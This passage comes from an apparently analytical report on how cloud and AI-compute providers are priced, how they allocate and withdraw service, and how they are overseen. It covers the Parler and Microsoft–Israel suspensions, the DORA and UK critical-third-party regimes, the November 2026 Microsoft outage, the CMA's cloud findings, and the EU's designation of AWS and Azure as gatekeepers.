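| $3 million | $6.3 million | $1.2 million | 60% |
| $1 million | $8.1 million | Less than nothing | More than 100% |

On these terms, a customer that moves less than about $1.67 million of its usage to a rival loses money even if the rival charges nothing. An equally efficient rival could win the whole account but not a small part of it, which is where a new provider usually starts.

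Customers often have to switch providers gradually for technical reasons. Software for Amazon's Trainium chips doesn't run on Nvidia's. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Cloud companies have also charged "egress fees" for taking data out, although they charge nothing to bring it in. Competition authorities looking for remedies therefore have to consider discounts and technical barriers together.

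The numbers in the example are invented but plausible. The FTC found that Google publicly offered about 56 percent off some GPU services for a three-year commitment, while one industry guide considered 6 percent reasonable for a customer spending $1 million a year with AWS. Negotiated discounts are private. Predictable demand saves a provider money, so some discount for it is reasonable. But if a customer moves $3 million of use to a rival and firmly commits to the other $7 million, its remaining demand is still predictable. If the provider cuts the discount on that $7 million by more than its cost of serving that demand rises, the difference works as a penalty for using a rival.

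Such a penalty matters less while every provider is sold out, because a rival with no free machines can't take on the customer at any price. It would matter more if providers had spare capacity. In both cases, a cheap commitment encourages customers to reserve more than they need, as the complaint about hoarding suggests.

Providers attract customers earlier by giving away credits for their cloud services to start-ups, students, publicly funded researchers and government agencies. The credits help people who couldn't otherwise pay, but France's competition authority, which Ramzanali quotes, observed that they reach customers who are "making long-term structural choices". A start-up that builds its product with one provider's tools may find it expensive to leave when its credits run out. Start-ups whose investors have a partnership with the provider often receive more credits, and smaller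 cloud providers can't afford to give as much. In a summary of its study, the FTC listed the effects of credits, committed spending and egress fees among the questions it had left open.

### When a provider ends service

Every large cloud company has acceptable-use terms, which list what customers may not do with its machines. The company writes the terms, decides whether a customer has broken them and carries out the penalty.

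AWS used these terms against Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Over several weeks, AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. On 9 January it told Parler in writing that the network had no effective way of removing such posts and that AWS would suspend its service just before midnight the next day. AWS offered to preserve Parler's data and help with a move. Parler had a little over a day's notice of the suspension and nobody independent to appeal to before the site went down.

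Parler then sued, arguing that AWS had broken a promise to allow 30 days to correct any breach, and had conspired to destroy it with Twitter, a rival network that was also an AWS customer. On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. She found that the contract also let AWS suspend or end service immediately when a customer broke the rules, and that Parler had not denied breaking them. She thought the evidence of a conspiracy was very slight. Free-speech rights under the US Constitution didn't apply because AWS is a private company. The ruling covered only emergency relief, and Parler withdrew the case in March before the court could decide it fully. By then Parler had found another host, after about five weeks offline. If AWS had been under a duty to serve, the judge would have had to consider whether its rules were reasonable, as well as whether it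 had followed them.

The second case involved a much more powerful customer. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier review had found no evidence of a breach, but Microsoft ordered another after the reports, with help from an outside law firm. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, because the company had promised customers not to read their data.

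On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that Microsoft had therefore disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The ministry kept its other services, including cybersecurity. Microsoft gave its reasons publicly, and the ministry had in practice seven weeks' warning, because it could see from the newspaper report what Microsoft was likely to investigate. The *Guardian* later reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article. Microsoft announced no independent appeal, though a defence ministry can argue its own case well with a supplier.

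Unlike Parler and the ministry, the people whose calls were recorded had no contract with the provider to rely on. They also had no way of knowing where the recordings were stored, so they depended on journalists to discover how Microsoft's services were being used and on Microsoft to object.

### Why providers want discretion

Security is the strongest reason for letting a provider act at once. A customer using rented servers to attack a bank would exploit a week's notice. Providers also face legal risk if they keep serving customers after learning of a crime, and sanctions or customer-screening laws require some refusals. But neither security nor the law justifies denying a suspended customer a prompt review by someone who didn't make the original decision. AWS had been discussing Parler's posts with Parler for weeks, so there was time to arrange a review.

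The main argument for letting providers decide who gets priority is efficiency. Demand changes by the hour, and a provider that can move machines between teams, or take back interruptible ones, leaves fewer idle. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, attributed part of the growth in its cloud business in mid-2026 to managing its processors better. Requiring a regulator to approve each transfer would waste a good deal of capacity. Requiring providers to publish the share they hold back for on-demand customers would waste much less, although a provider might object that it would help competitors guess its plans.

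A provider's discretion over whom to serve can also protect smaller customers. Early in 2026, two companies each asked to buy all of AWS's capacity for the year on Graviton, its own general-purpose processor. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy refused both, citing other customers' needs (Miller 2026, *Amazon CEO Says AWS Still Has Capacity Constraints*). A provider required to serve the first buyer or the highest bidder might have had to agree.

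## Why does no single regulator oversee these decisions?

Amazon refused to sell two customers its whole supply of Graviton processors for the year. It didn't need anyone's permission to refuse, and it wouldn't have needed permission to agree. An American telephone company in the 1960s had much less freedom because, as a common carrier, it had to offer everyone service on reasonable terms, at prices it filed with a regulator. Many people at the time expected computing to be regulated the same way.

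### The computer utility

In the early 1960s, a computer could fill a room, and most companies couldn't afford one. Engineers had just developed time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once from terminals connected by telephone lines. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, suggested in a 1961 lecture that computing might one day become a public utility like the telephone system. Douglas Parkhill developed the idea in a 1966 book, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*. He envisioned large central plants selling computing to customers who paid for what they used, much as Amazon Web Services (AWS) does now.

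In 1966, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, opened an inquiry into whether its rules covered services that combined computing and communications. The question arose because time-sharing firms depended on telephone lines and telephone companies wanted to sell computing themselves.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) left data processing unregulated in its 1971 decision, now known as Computer I. It found that many firms competed to sell data processing and that new ones could enter easily, so customers didn't need a regulator to protect them. But the FCC worried that telephone monopolies could overcharge callers and use the money to sell computing below cost, or give rival computing firms poor lines. It therefore made the larger telephone companies sell data processing only through a separate company with its own accounts, staff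 and equipment. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld most of the scheme but struck down rules aimed at the data processing companies, because Congress had given the FCC no authority over that market.

The boundary between communications and data processing soon became hard to draw, since a network that stores or converts a message is also processing data. In 1980 Computer II replaced it with a distinction between "basic" services, which carry information unchanged, and "enhanced" services, which process it in some way. Telephone companies kept their common-carrier duties for basic services and had to sell them to competing providers of enhanced services on the same terms they gave their own. Enhanced services had no such duties. In 1986 Computer III let telephone companies drop the separate subsidiaries if they followed accounting and interconnection rules.

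Congress wrote a similar distinction into the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Its definition of an "information service" includes offering a capability for storing, transforming or processing information via telecommunications, all of which a cloud company does. The FCC may treat a company as a common carrier under the Act only to the extent that it provides telecommunications services, so it can't impose a duty to serve on AWS just because customers reach AWS over a network. The FCC and the courts have since argued for two decades about how to classify home broadband, but hardly anyone has proposed reclassifying cloud services as telecommunications. European law makes a comparable division, with one set of rules for carrying signals and a lighter set for services that people reach over the network.

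The Computer Inquiries rested on a finding about a market in 1971, and should not be read as a permanent judgment that computing is no concern of the public. Today three companies take most of the cloud's revenue, and a large block of AI chips costs billions of dollars. New firms such as SpaceX do still enter, but few have as much money. The FCC also imposed strict duties on the telephone companies, whose lines every computing firm needed. AI developers now need cloud companies in much the same way, but no American agency has a standing duty to protect them from a cloud company that also competes with them.

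### Who can review each decision

Other bodies can review parts of what providers do. The table lists their main powers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

| Decision | Body with power | What triggers it | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | US: local planning boards and state utility commissions. EU: national planning and energy authorities. UK: local councils, ministers and Ofgem, the energy regulator | An application to build or to connect to the grid | Whether the country needs the capacity, and which customers will get it |
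| Pricing | US: FTC and Justice Department. EU: European Commission and national competition authorities. UK: Competition and Markets Authority | Suspected abuse of market power, a merger, or special status such as "gatekeeper" in the EU | In most cases, a price that is merely high |
| Allocating | The same competition authorities. US: also the Commerce Department, through export controls | Unlawful exclusion of a rival, or a customer from a restricted country | The ordinary division of chips between a firm's own laboratory and its customers |
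| Ending service | Courts in all three. EU: also digital services regulators | A customer's lawsuit or, in the EU, a suspension over content the customer stored | Most refusals that the contract allows, and harm to people who aren't customers |
| Keeping service running | US: federal bank regulators. EU: financial supervisors and cybersecurity authorities. UK: financial regulators and the data protection regulator | Banks' use of the service or, in the EU and UK, being a cloud company above a certain size | US: customers other than banks. EU and UK: other sectors' dependence on the same firm |
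| Reporting dangerous use | EU: police. US and UK: nobody with a general power | A hosting company's suspicion of a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety | Anything the company hasn't noticed, since it has no general duty to monitor |

Most of these powers apply because a firm has market power, needs electricity, or serves foreigners or banks, not because it is an important supplier of computing. A provider in Texas with 3 percent of the market, its own gas turbines and only American AI laboratories as customers might need a building permit, an air pollution permit and little else. If it gave one laboratory all its machines and turned every other developer away, probably no official would have grounds to question the decision.

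The EU does regulate cloud companies directly, whoever their customers are. Its NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires them to manage risks to their systems and send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. Its Data Act requires them to let customers switch to a competitor. But the authorities that enforce these rules have no say in how much computing capacity a provider builds or whom it serves first.

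The row on allocation has the fewest entries. Competition authorities can act if a dominant firm withholds chips from a rival to weaken it, but they would have to show dominance and harm to competition. None of these bodies must consider a complaint from a university that waits six months for machines because the provider served a larger customer first.

### What the new AI laws add

Recent AI laws mostly apply to companies that develop or use AI, even where they set thresholds by the amount of computing.

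The EU AI Act uses "provider" to mean a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. Amazon is a provider when it offers its Nova models, but not when it rents chips to another developer. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. The cloud company that ran the training might be able to estimate that number from its billing records, but it has no duty to tell anyone. A clause on high-risk systems comes closer to imposing a duty, since it will require developers and their suppliers of tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical help the developer needs. Some cloud services might fall under that clause, but the cloud company would owe the help to its customer, not to the public.

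California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might train such models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 left that duty out, but it created a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

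Federal attempts to override state AI laws don't add a duty either. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal replacement. Under the order, the draft may not override state laws on AI computing and data centre infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. States would therefore keep much of their freedom to regulate providers, and the federal government would take on no new responsibility for those providers. The order also told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, although the agency had decided in 1971 not to regulate data processing. In March 2026 the White House advised Congress against creating a new AI regulator and said that existing agencies should deal with AI in their own sectors.

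A company that only rents out machines has no duties under the AI Act's rules for models or under SB 53. Most large providers also develop models, which gives them the same duties as any other developer. Officials may learn something about Google's computing when Google reports on Gemini, but nothing about the chips it rents to others.

### How banks brought supervisors into the cloud

Financial supervisors have more power over cloud companies than regulators of other sectors do, because banks depend on the cloud and supervisors are responsible for the banks. Overseeing computing services through the banks that use them is older than the Computer Inquiries. In 1962 the US Congress allowed small banks to share computer centres on condition that federal regulators could inspect the work, and bank regulators can still examine services that outside companies perform for banks.

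The newer European regimes grew out of concern about concentration. Claims Journal's *Tech Giants Face More BOE Scrutiny Under Supplier Risk Rules* (2024) cites a 2020 Bank of England survey in which roughly 70 percent of British banks and 80 percent of insurers that used the cloud for infrastructure relied on just two providers. A bank can check its own contract with AWS but can't see how many other banks would fail at the same moment. In 2021 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that this reliance could make the financial system less stable unless regulators oversaw the providers' resilience more directly, according to HM Treasury (2024).

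The EU was the first to put such a regime into effect. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires every bank, insurer and investment firm to keep a register of its technology contracts. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the supervision of banking, insurance and securities markets, collected the registers and used them to identify the most important suppliers, as HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* explains. Their criteria included how much of the financial system relied on a supplier and how hard it would be to replace. On 18 November 2025 they published their first list of critical providers, which EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced. The list named 19 providers, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft,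 Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

One of the three authorities takes the lead for each designated company. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A company that obstructs an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, or about half a percent of a year's turnover in total. A company that rejects a recommendation only has to explain why within 60 days, though the authority can publish the refusal. If the risk is serious enough, national supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of the service. Suspension would be drastic for a bank that runs its payments on the service, so the threat may not be very credible.

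Distance also limits oversight. The Dora third-party list includes some European subsidiaries of American companies, but Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that supervisors' control over cloud providers could still be limited. An engineer in Ireland can answer questions about a data centre in Dublin, but people in Seattle may write the software that runs it and decide whether to change it.

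Britain's version is the critical third parties regime, which Parliament created in 2023. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then jointly oversee it. The first four companies came under the regime on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). They were the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and Oracle's UK company. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, none of which is a cloud provider, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

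The British regulators can make binding rules for these companies, whereas the European authorities can only recommend changes. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, designated companies must test how they would cope with severe scenarios, assess themselves, and report serious incidents in stages to the regulators and the affected financial firms. Regulators can also order a review by an outside expert. Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers, including designated ones.

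Both regimes meet the three tests for effective oversight unusually well, since supervisors have a duty, a flow of information and some power. But their scope is narrow. British oversight applies "only to the systemic services provided to the financial sector", according to the Treasury's press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). A supervisor could ask Microsoft whether banks' payments would survive the loss of a data centre, but couldn't use these powers to ask whether Microsoft charges a start-up too much.

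The designations are also based on what banks have already bought, and no specialised AI cloud is on either list. CoreWeave's largest customers are technology companies and AI laboratories, so a bank may depend on CoreWeave only indirectly, through an AI model that runs on its machines. Supervisors have noticed part of this problem. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under DORA oversight. These developers, too, would be covered because banks use them.

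Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures covered in the first annual DORA report, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). The figure shows why supervisors want to look at suppliers, but one year's data can't show whether doing so makes services more reliable.

### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Users began reporting trouble with Microsoft's email service, Outlook, at 16:17 GMT on 12 November 2026. Almost twelve hours later, Microsoft said its repairs weren't working as expected. Some servers had unexpectedly become unavailable, which overloaded the rest, according to *Microsoft outage nears 12-hour mark, with no clear timeline for full recovery* (Pala, 2026). *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that a routine capacity upgrade set off the failures, which disrupted hospitals,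 courts, airlines and businesses in at least 74 countries before Microsoft declared the outage over on 14 November.

The outage hit many sectors at once, and only one of them had supervisors with special powers over Microsoft. The service that failed was Microsoft 365, a package of finished office software that includes Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. Because this is not rented AI computing, the outage is little evidence of how often rented AI computing might fail.

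Nearly all of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) trusts lost email during a Microsoft outage, according to *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026). Some doctors went back to paper records, and some hospitals cancelled operations, including caesareans. Police forces couldn't receive crime reports online, and courts postponed cases. Minister Ian Murray, who answered for the government in the House of Commons, said that emergency departments had stayed open and that there had been no major impact on critical services, but he accepted that a longer outage could have been more serious.

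When the outage happened, Microsoft had been designated a critical third party in Britain for four months and under DORA for almost a year. Neither designation prevented the outage, and nobody has shown that either shortened it. But if Outlook counts among Microsoft's systemic services to finance, the British designation lets the Bank of England require an account of the failure, test the repairs and make a rule in response. The NHS and the courts have no supervisor with equivalent powers to act for them. They have contracts with Microsoft, but contracts give little leverage to customers that can't easily leave.

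Parliament, itself a Microsoft customer, restored normal service by 18:00 on 13 November and began reviewing how its members and staff could keep working without Microsoft, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Digital Service* (2026). That review is sensible, but it covers Parliament's own preparations. Microsoft's engineers are the ones who can find out why a routine upgrade had such large effects. Microsoft declared an internal "Code Red" to deal with the problem, according to Hale's *Microsoft declared an internal 'Code Red' after historic M365 outage* (2026).

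Other sectors lack the banks' protection for several reasons. Central banks already had a duty to watch for failures that spread from one institution to another, whereas a hospital inspector mostly checks one hospital at a time. The legal test for designation in Britain concerns the financial system, so cancelled hospital operations don't count towards it. Public bodies also have poorer records. DORA's designations began with a list of suppliers, but in UK Parliament's *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, complained that ministers had been unable to give her committee a list of the suppliers they paid or a total for technology spending.

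The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is before Parliament, would narrow the gap. It would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services and let ministers bring in more sectors, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) said. MPs were still debating amendments on 16 June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). In written evidence, Microsoft supported the bill's aim but asked for fairer and more predictable designation, a clearer distinction between data centres and cloud services, and no duplicate reporting. The request about duplicates is reasonable, because a company repairing a global outage shouldn't have to write six different reports about it in the first 24 hours.

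### Is dispersed oversight a mistake?

Splitting oversight among several regulators puts specialists in charge of what they understand. A bank supervisor knows which payments must clear by the end of the day, and an electricity regulator knows how much a new substation costs. A single compute regulator would have to hire both kinds of specialist, along with chip engineers and competition economists, and it would probably recruit many of them from the companies it regulated.

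A single regulator could also come to serve the industry it oversees, a problem known as capture. An agency devoted to the cloud would deal mostly with a few very rich companies. If several agencies share the work, a company has to win over all of them, and one agency's mistake doesn't decide everything. If the FCC had been in charge of all computing in 1971 and had chosen to regulate its prices, firms with new ideas might have needed its approval to sell them. Europe and Britain can also learn from each other by trying different powers over the same four cloud companies.

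The argument about capture is weaker than it looks, though, because some agencies are easy to overwhelm one at a time, even if they are hard to capture together. A county planning board with two lawyers may have to negotiate with Amazon over a data centre worth more than everything else in the county. An agency can also resist all pressure from the industry and still do nothing because the matter is outside its authority.

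The more serious problem is that no one has all the relevant information. Suppose Microsoft plans a large new data centre. The county knows how much water it will use, and the utility knows how much power. Investors can see the company's total commitments in its accounts. Financial supervisors may know which banks will rely on the site. None of them knows what share of the chips will go to a single AI laboratory, and nobody is responsible for combining what they do know. Confidentiality rules also limit whom agencies can share much of this information with.

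Nobody weighs one sector's needs against another's. If a bank supervisor persuades a cloud company to reserve spare machines for payments, banks become safer. But if machines are scarce, a hospital can't use the reserved ones, and it has no say in the decision. Each regulator could do its job well and still leave the least protected customers with most of the risk.

Closer cooperation would solve some of this without a new agency. Three British regulators already oversee critical third parties jointly, and they have signed an agreement to share information with the European authorities that run DORA. Governments could extend such agreements to energy, health and competition regulators at modest cost, and require public bodies to keep registers of their cloud contracts as banks do. But agencies can share only the information they have collected. Even together, they wouldn't know how Google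 divides its chips between Google DeepMind and its customers, because none of them has a duty to ask.

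## What can competition authorities require of cloud providers?

A competition authority can order a company to hand over internal documents about how it treats its customers, as the FTC did when it studied three AI partnerships. If the documents show that the company has market power and is weakening its rivals, the authority may also be able to require the company to change how it does business. British and European officials have both used such powers to examine AWS and Microsoft. They reached similar conclusions about the market but acted on them quite differently.

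### Britain's findings

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began studying the cloud market in 2022, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took over with a full investigation in 2023, according to the law firm Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*. The CMA panel published its decision on 31 July 2025. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and that this spending had grown by nearly 30 percent a year since 2020. AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) market across the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5 to 10 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider in a year.

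Satisfied customers also stay with their provider, so a low switching rate alone proves little. But the panel also found that AWS and Microsoft had for years earned substantially more than their cost of capital, and in a competitive market rivals would normally have reduced such profits. It blamed the expense of building data centres, egress fees for taking data out, and technical differences that make it hard to replace one cloud's services with another's. As an illustration, the panel said that customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year if prices were 5 percent higher than in a competitive market. It did not measure an actual overcharge, and some prices had fallen.

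The panel cleared two practices that worry many critics, free credits and discounts for committed spending. It concluded that the credits were not harming competition, though they might if they grew, and that rivals could profitably compete against the discounts. Because the panel studied how real agreements worked, its decision is better evidence than any hypothetical example of how such discounts might shut rivals out. It is probably weaker evidence about commitments as large as Anthropic's to Google and Amazon.

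The panel concluded that renting out AI chips had not yet changed competition in ordinary cloud services. A company can't replace its general-purpose servers with a cluster of GPUs, and the customers for such clusters were mostly a small number of AI developers. This conclusion is a reasonable answer to whether AI would loosen AWS's and Microsoft's hold on businesses, but it doesn't establish whether the market for large clusters is competitive, which matters to an AI start-up.

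### Promises in place of an investigation

The panel asked the CMA's board to prioritise investigating whether AWS and Microsoft should have "strategic market status". A 2024 law created this status, which allows the CMA to set conduct rules for a company that holds it and to fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. The panel called its recommendations "the only effective remedy capable of comprehensively addressing" the harm it had found.

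On 31 March 2026, the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary commitments from AWS and Microsoft to lower egress fees and make their services work better with other clouds. Steptoe calls the settlement exceptional because it came before the CMA had opened any formal investigation of strategic market status in the cloud. The firm approves of the CMA's pragmatism and mentions that the agency had lost 20 to 30 percent of its staff in areas such as cartel enforcement.

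*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the CMA checked on progress in October. AWS and Microsoft had connected their data centres directly to competitors', starting with Google's, and had stopped charging customers who move their data to another provider. They had also begun taking requests for better links between services and offering AI tools that help customers move. The CMA still wants them to make it easier to manage logins and permissions across several clouds. It will report again in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation. AWS welcomed the update and pointed to its investment in tools that work across clouds.

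Six months is fast for competition policy, since a formal investigation could have taken nine months before the CMA wrote its first rule, and the companies might then have gone to court. But EU law will ban switching fees from January 2027 anyway, so ending them in Britain too was probably among the cheapest things the companies could offer. The commitments are also hard to enforce because they are voluntary. If Microsoft brought the fees back, the CMA couldn't fine it and would have to start the investigation it put off in March. An opinion article in Computer Weekly, *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance*, argued that the CMA needed enforceable commitments because big technology companies often find ways around regulators' instructions.

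### The separate case about Microsoft's software

The commitments did not cover one of the panel's main complaints, about how Microsoft licenses its software. Many companies need Windows Server or Microsoft's databases wherever they run their systems. The CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for such software than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. They therefore start with a higher cost, however efficient their data centres are.

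The CMA opened an investigation into this in May 2026. On 16 October it proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including Windows, Office, server software, databases and security tools. The consultation has closed, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. Microsoft disagrees and says all its products are open and interoperable. It also welcomed what it saw as a finding that its position in the cloud doesn't warrant the same status.

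If the CMA goes ahead with its proposal, it could make Microsoft license its software to rival clouds on better terms. It also plans to check whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. The proposal doesn't cover Azure itself, so it would give the CMA no new power over who gets access to Microsoft's AI chips.

### How the EU designated AWS and Azure

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts permanent duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) lists the thresholds that normally make a company a gatekeeper. The company needs annual turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion, and its service needs 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It must also have kept up such numbers for three years.

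Amazon and Microsoft easily pass the financial test, but the test based on user numbers suits online shops and social networks better than cloud services. An airline that runs its booking site on AWS is one customer with one contract, but it is hard to say whether its passengers count as AWS users, or how many there are.

The Act also allows the European Commission to designate a service that falls below the thresholds after an investigation. The Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025, with help from the Dutch competition authority. It told Amazon and Microsoft in June 2026 that it expected to designate both services, and did so on 8 December. The Commission explains in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* that it made the decision because the two are the largest cloud providers in the EU, have led the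 market for nearly two decades and use proprietary features that make leaving difficult. It adds that heavy investment in AI is reinforcing their position.

The European Commission has given AI more weight than the CMA did. In July 2025 the CMA thought AI played a limited part in customers' choice of cloud. Eleven months later, the Commission's press release *Commission reaches preliminary position* (2026) described the companies' AI tools and partnerships as "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". This view was provisional, and the press release contains no figures to support it. But businesses adopted AI quickly in those months, so both statements may have been right at the time.

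Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Amazon will challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft complained regulators had ignored the growing power of Google Cloud. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* that Amazon's spokesperson called the designation wrong on the facts and the law. Andrew DeVore, one of Amazon's lawyers, wrote that the designation could deter investment in infrastructure, slow access to AI and raise costs for European organisations. The campaigners who welcomed the Commission's provisional view disagree. In the Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, Max von Thun accuses both companies of using their dominance to lock in customers and extract excessive profits from them.

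Microsoft's point about Google is reasonable, at least for AI. The Commission started with the two market leaders because Google had a small share of the European cloud market when the CMA measured it. But Google owns more AI chips than any other company, so a list of gatekeepers for AI computing would probably begin with Google. The Commission's list is based on the older business of hosting companies' software and data.

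### What gatekeepers must do

AWS and Azure have until June 2027 to comply, and Amazon's appeal won't delay that unless a court suspends the decision. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20 percent for repeating an offence. If a company breaks the rules systematically, the Commission can order it to sell part of its business.

Article 6(6) of the Act bars a gatekeeper from restricting end users' switching between software and services that they access through its platform. Kirkwood suggests that the Commission could use this article to unbundle a cloud company's software from its infrastructure. Article 6(9) requires the gatekeeper to let end users take their data elsewhere free of charge, including through continuous, real-time access. A customer could then keep an up-to-date copy with a second provider while preparing to move.

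Article 5(8) of the EU's Digital Markets Act bars a gatekeeper from making people sign up for one of its designated platform services as a condition of using another. Microsoft couldn't require Azure customers to join LinkedIn, for example. A company is more likely to tie its AI models to its chips, and Article 5(8) wouldn't ordinarily prevent that, because a model isn't a separate designated service.

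A Commission official also told reporters that the companies may not use information from customers' services on their clouds to compete with those customers, Faisal writes. This duty may be the most useful to an AI developer, since it addresses a risk listed in Anthropic's prospectus. From June 2027, AWS and Azure could face a fine for using information this way, but Google Cloud won't be under the same duty. The official added that gatekeepers can't impose disproportionate penalties on customers who end a contract.

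Lawmakers wrote most of the Act's duties with phones and online shops in mind, and those duties fit cloud computing poorly. Articles 6(6) and 6(9) protect "end users", which the Act distinguishes from "business users" who use a platform to supply goods or services to others. A start-up that rents chips to run a chatbot for the public looks more like a business user, so it might not be able to rely on the broader right to switch, although a different article gives business users access to their own data. The Act also requires gatekeepers to give business users fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to clouds. That requirement is the closest European law comes to a duty to serve customers fairly, and it doesn't apply to computing capacity, even at AWS and Azure.

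The Commission knows that the Act's duties may not suit cloud services. In November 2025 it opened a third investigation, into whether the duties deal properly with unfair practices in the cloud, which could lead it to update them. *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) confirms that this investigation was still under way when the Commission designated AWS and Azure. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, has said that cloud providers may face interoperability requirements in future. *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that she told reporters the aim was for cloud services to "compete on merit". That aim concerns competition between providers, and a rule for sharing out scarce chips would need a different aim.

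### The Data Act and the right to leave

The EU's Data Act covers almost every cloud provider with customers in the EU, whatever its size, including Google Cloud and specialised AI clouds as well as the two gatekeepers. Its switching rules have applied since September 2025. A customer can give up to two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible.

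When a customer switches providers, the cloud provider may currently charge only what the switch costs it. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for switching at all, even for transferring the data, as GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) explains. Customers who use two clouds side by side may still have to pay the cost of moving data between them.

The technical duties depend on what the customer rents. A provider of raw infrastructure must take reasonable measures to help the customer get comparable results from a similar service elsewhere. Providers of other cloud services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a usable form. The Act doesn't require providers to develop new technology for a competitor's benefit, so Amazon wouldn't have to make software for its Trainium chips run on Nvidia's.

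In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Data Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would exempt some older contracts, mainly those for custom-made services and those with smaller providers, from most of the switching rules. It would make little difference to customers who rent AI chips, because the exemption does not cover raw infrastructure and the January ban on charges would remain.

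The ban on switching charges will help a small business with a large photo archive much more than it helps an AI laboratory. If a provider charged five cents a gigabyte, moving a million gigabytes would cost $50,000. A laboratory that rents 10,000 chips at $5 an hour each spends that much every hour. Its main obstacles to switching are software written for one kind of chip and a contract that may have years to run. GeekRadar notes that early termination terms are separate from switching charges, so a customer that has reserved a cluster for five years may be able to move its data without a switching charge and still owe the provider a large sum for leaving early.

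### When refusing a customer is unlawful

None of these rules helps a start-up that can't get computing power in the first place. If AWS refused to serve it, the start-up would have to argue that the refusal itself broke competition law.

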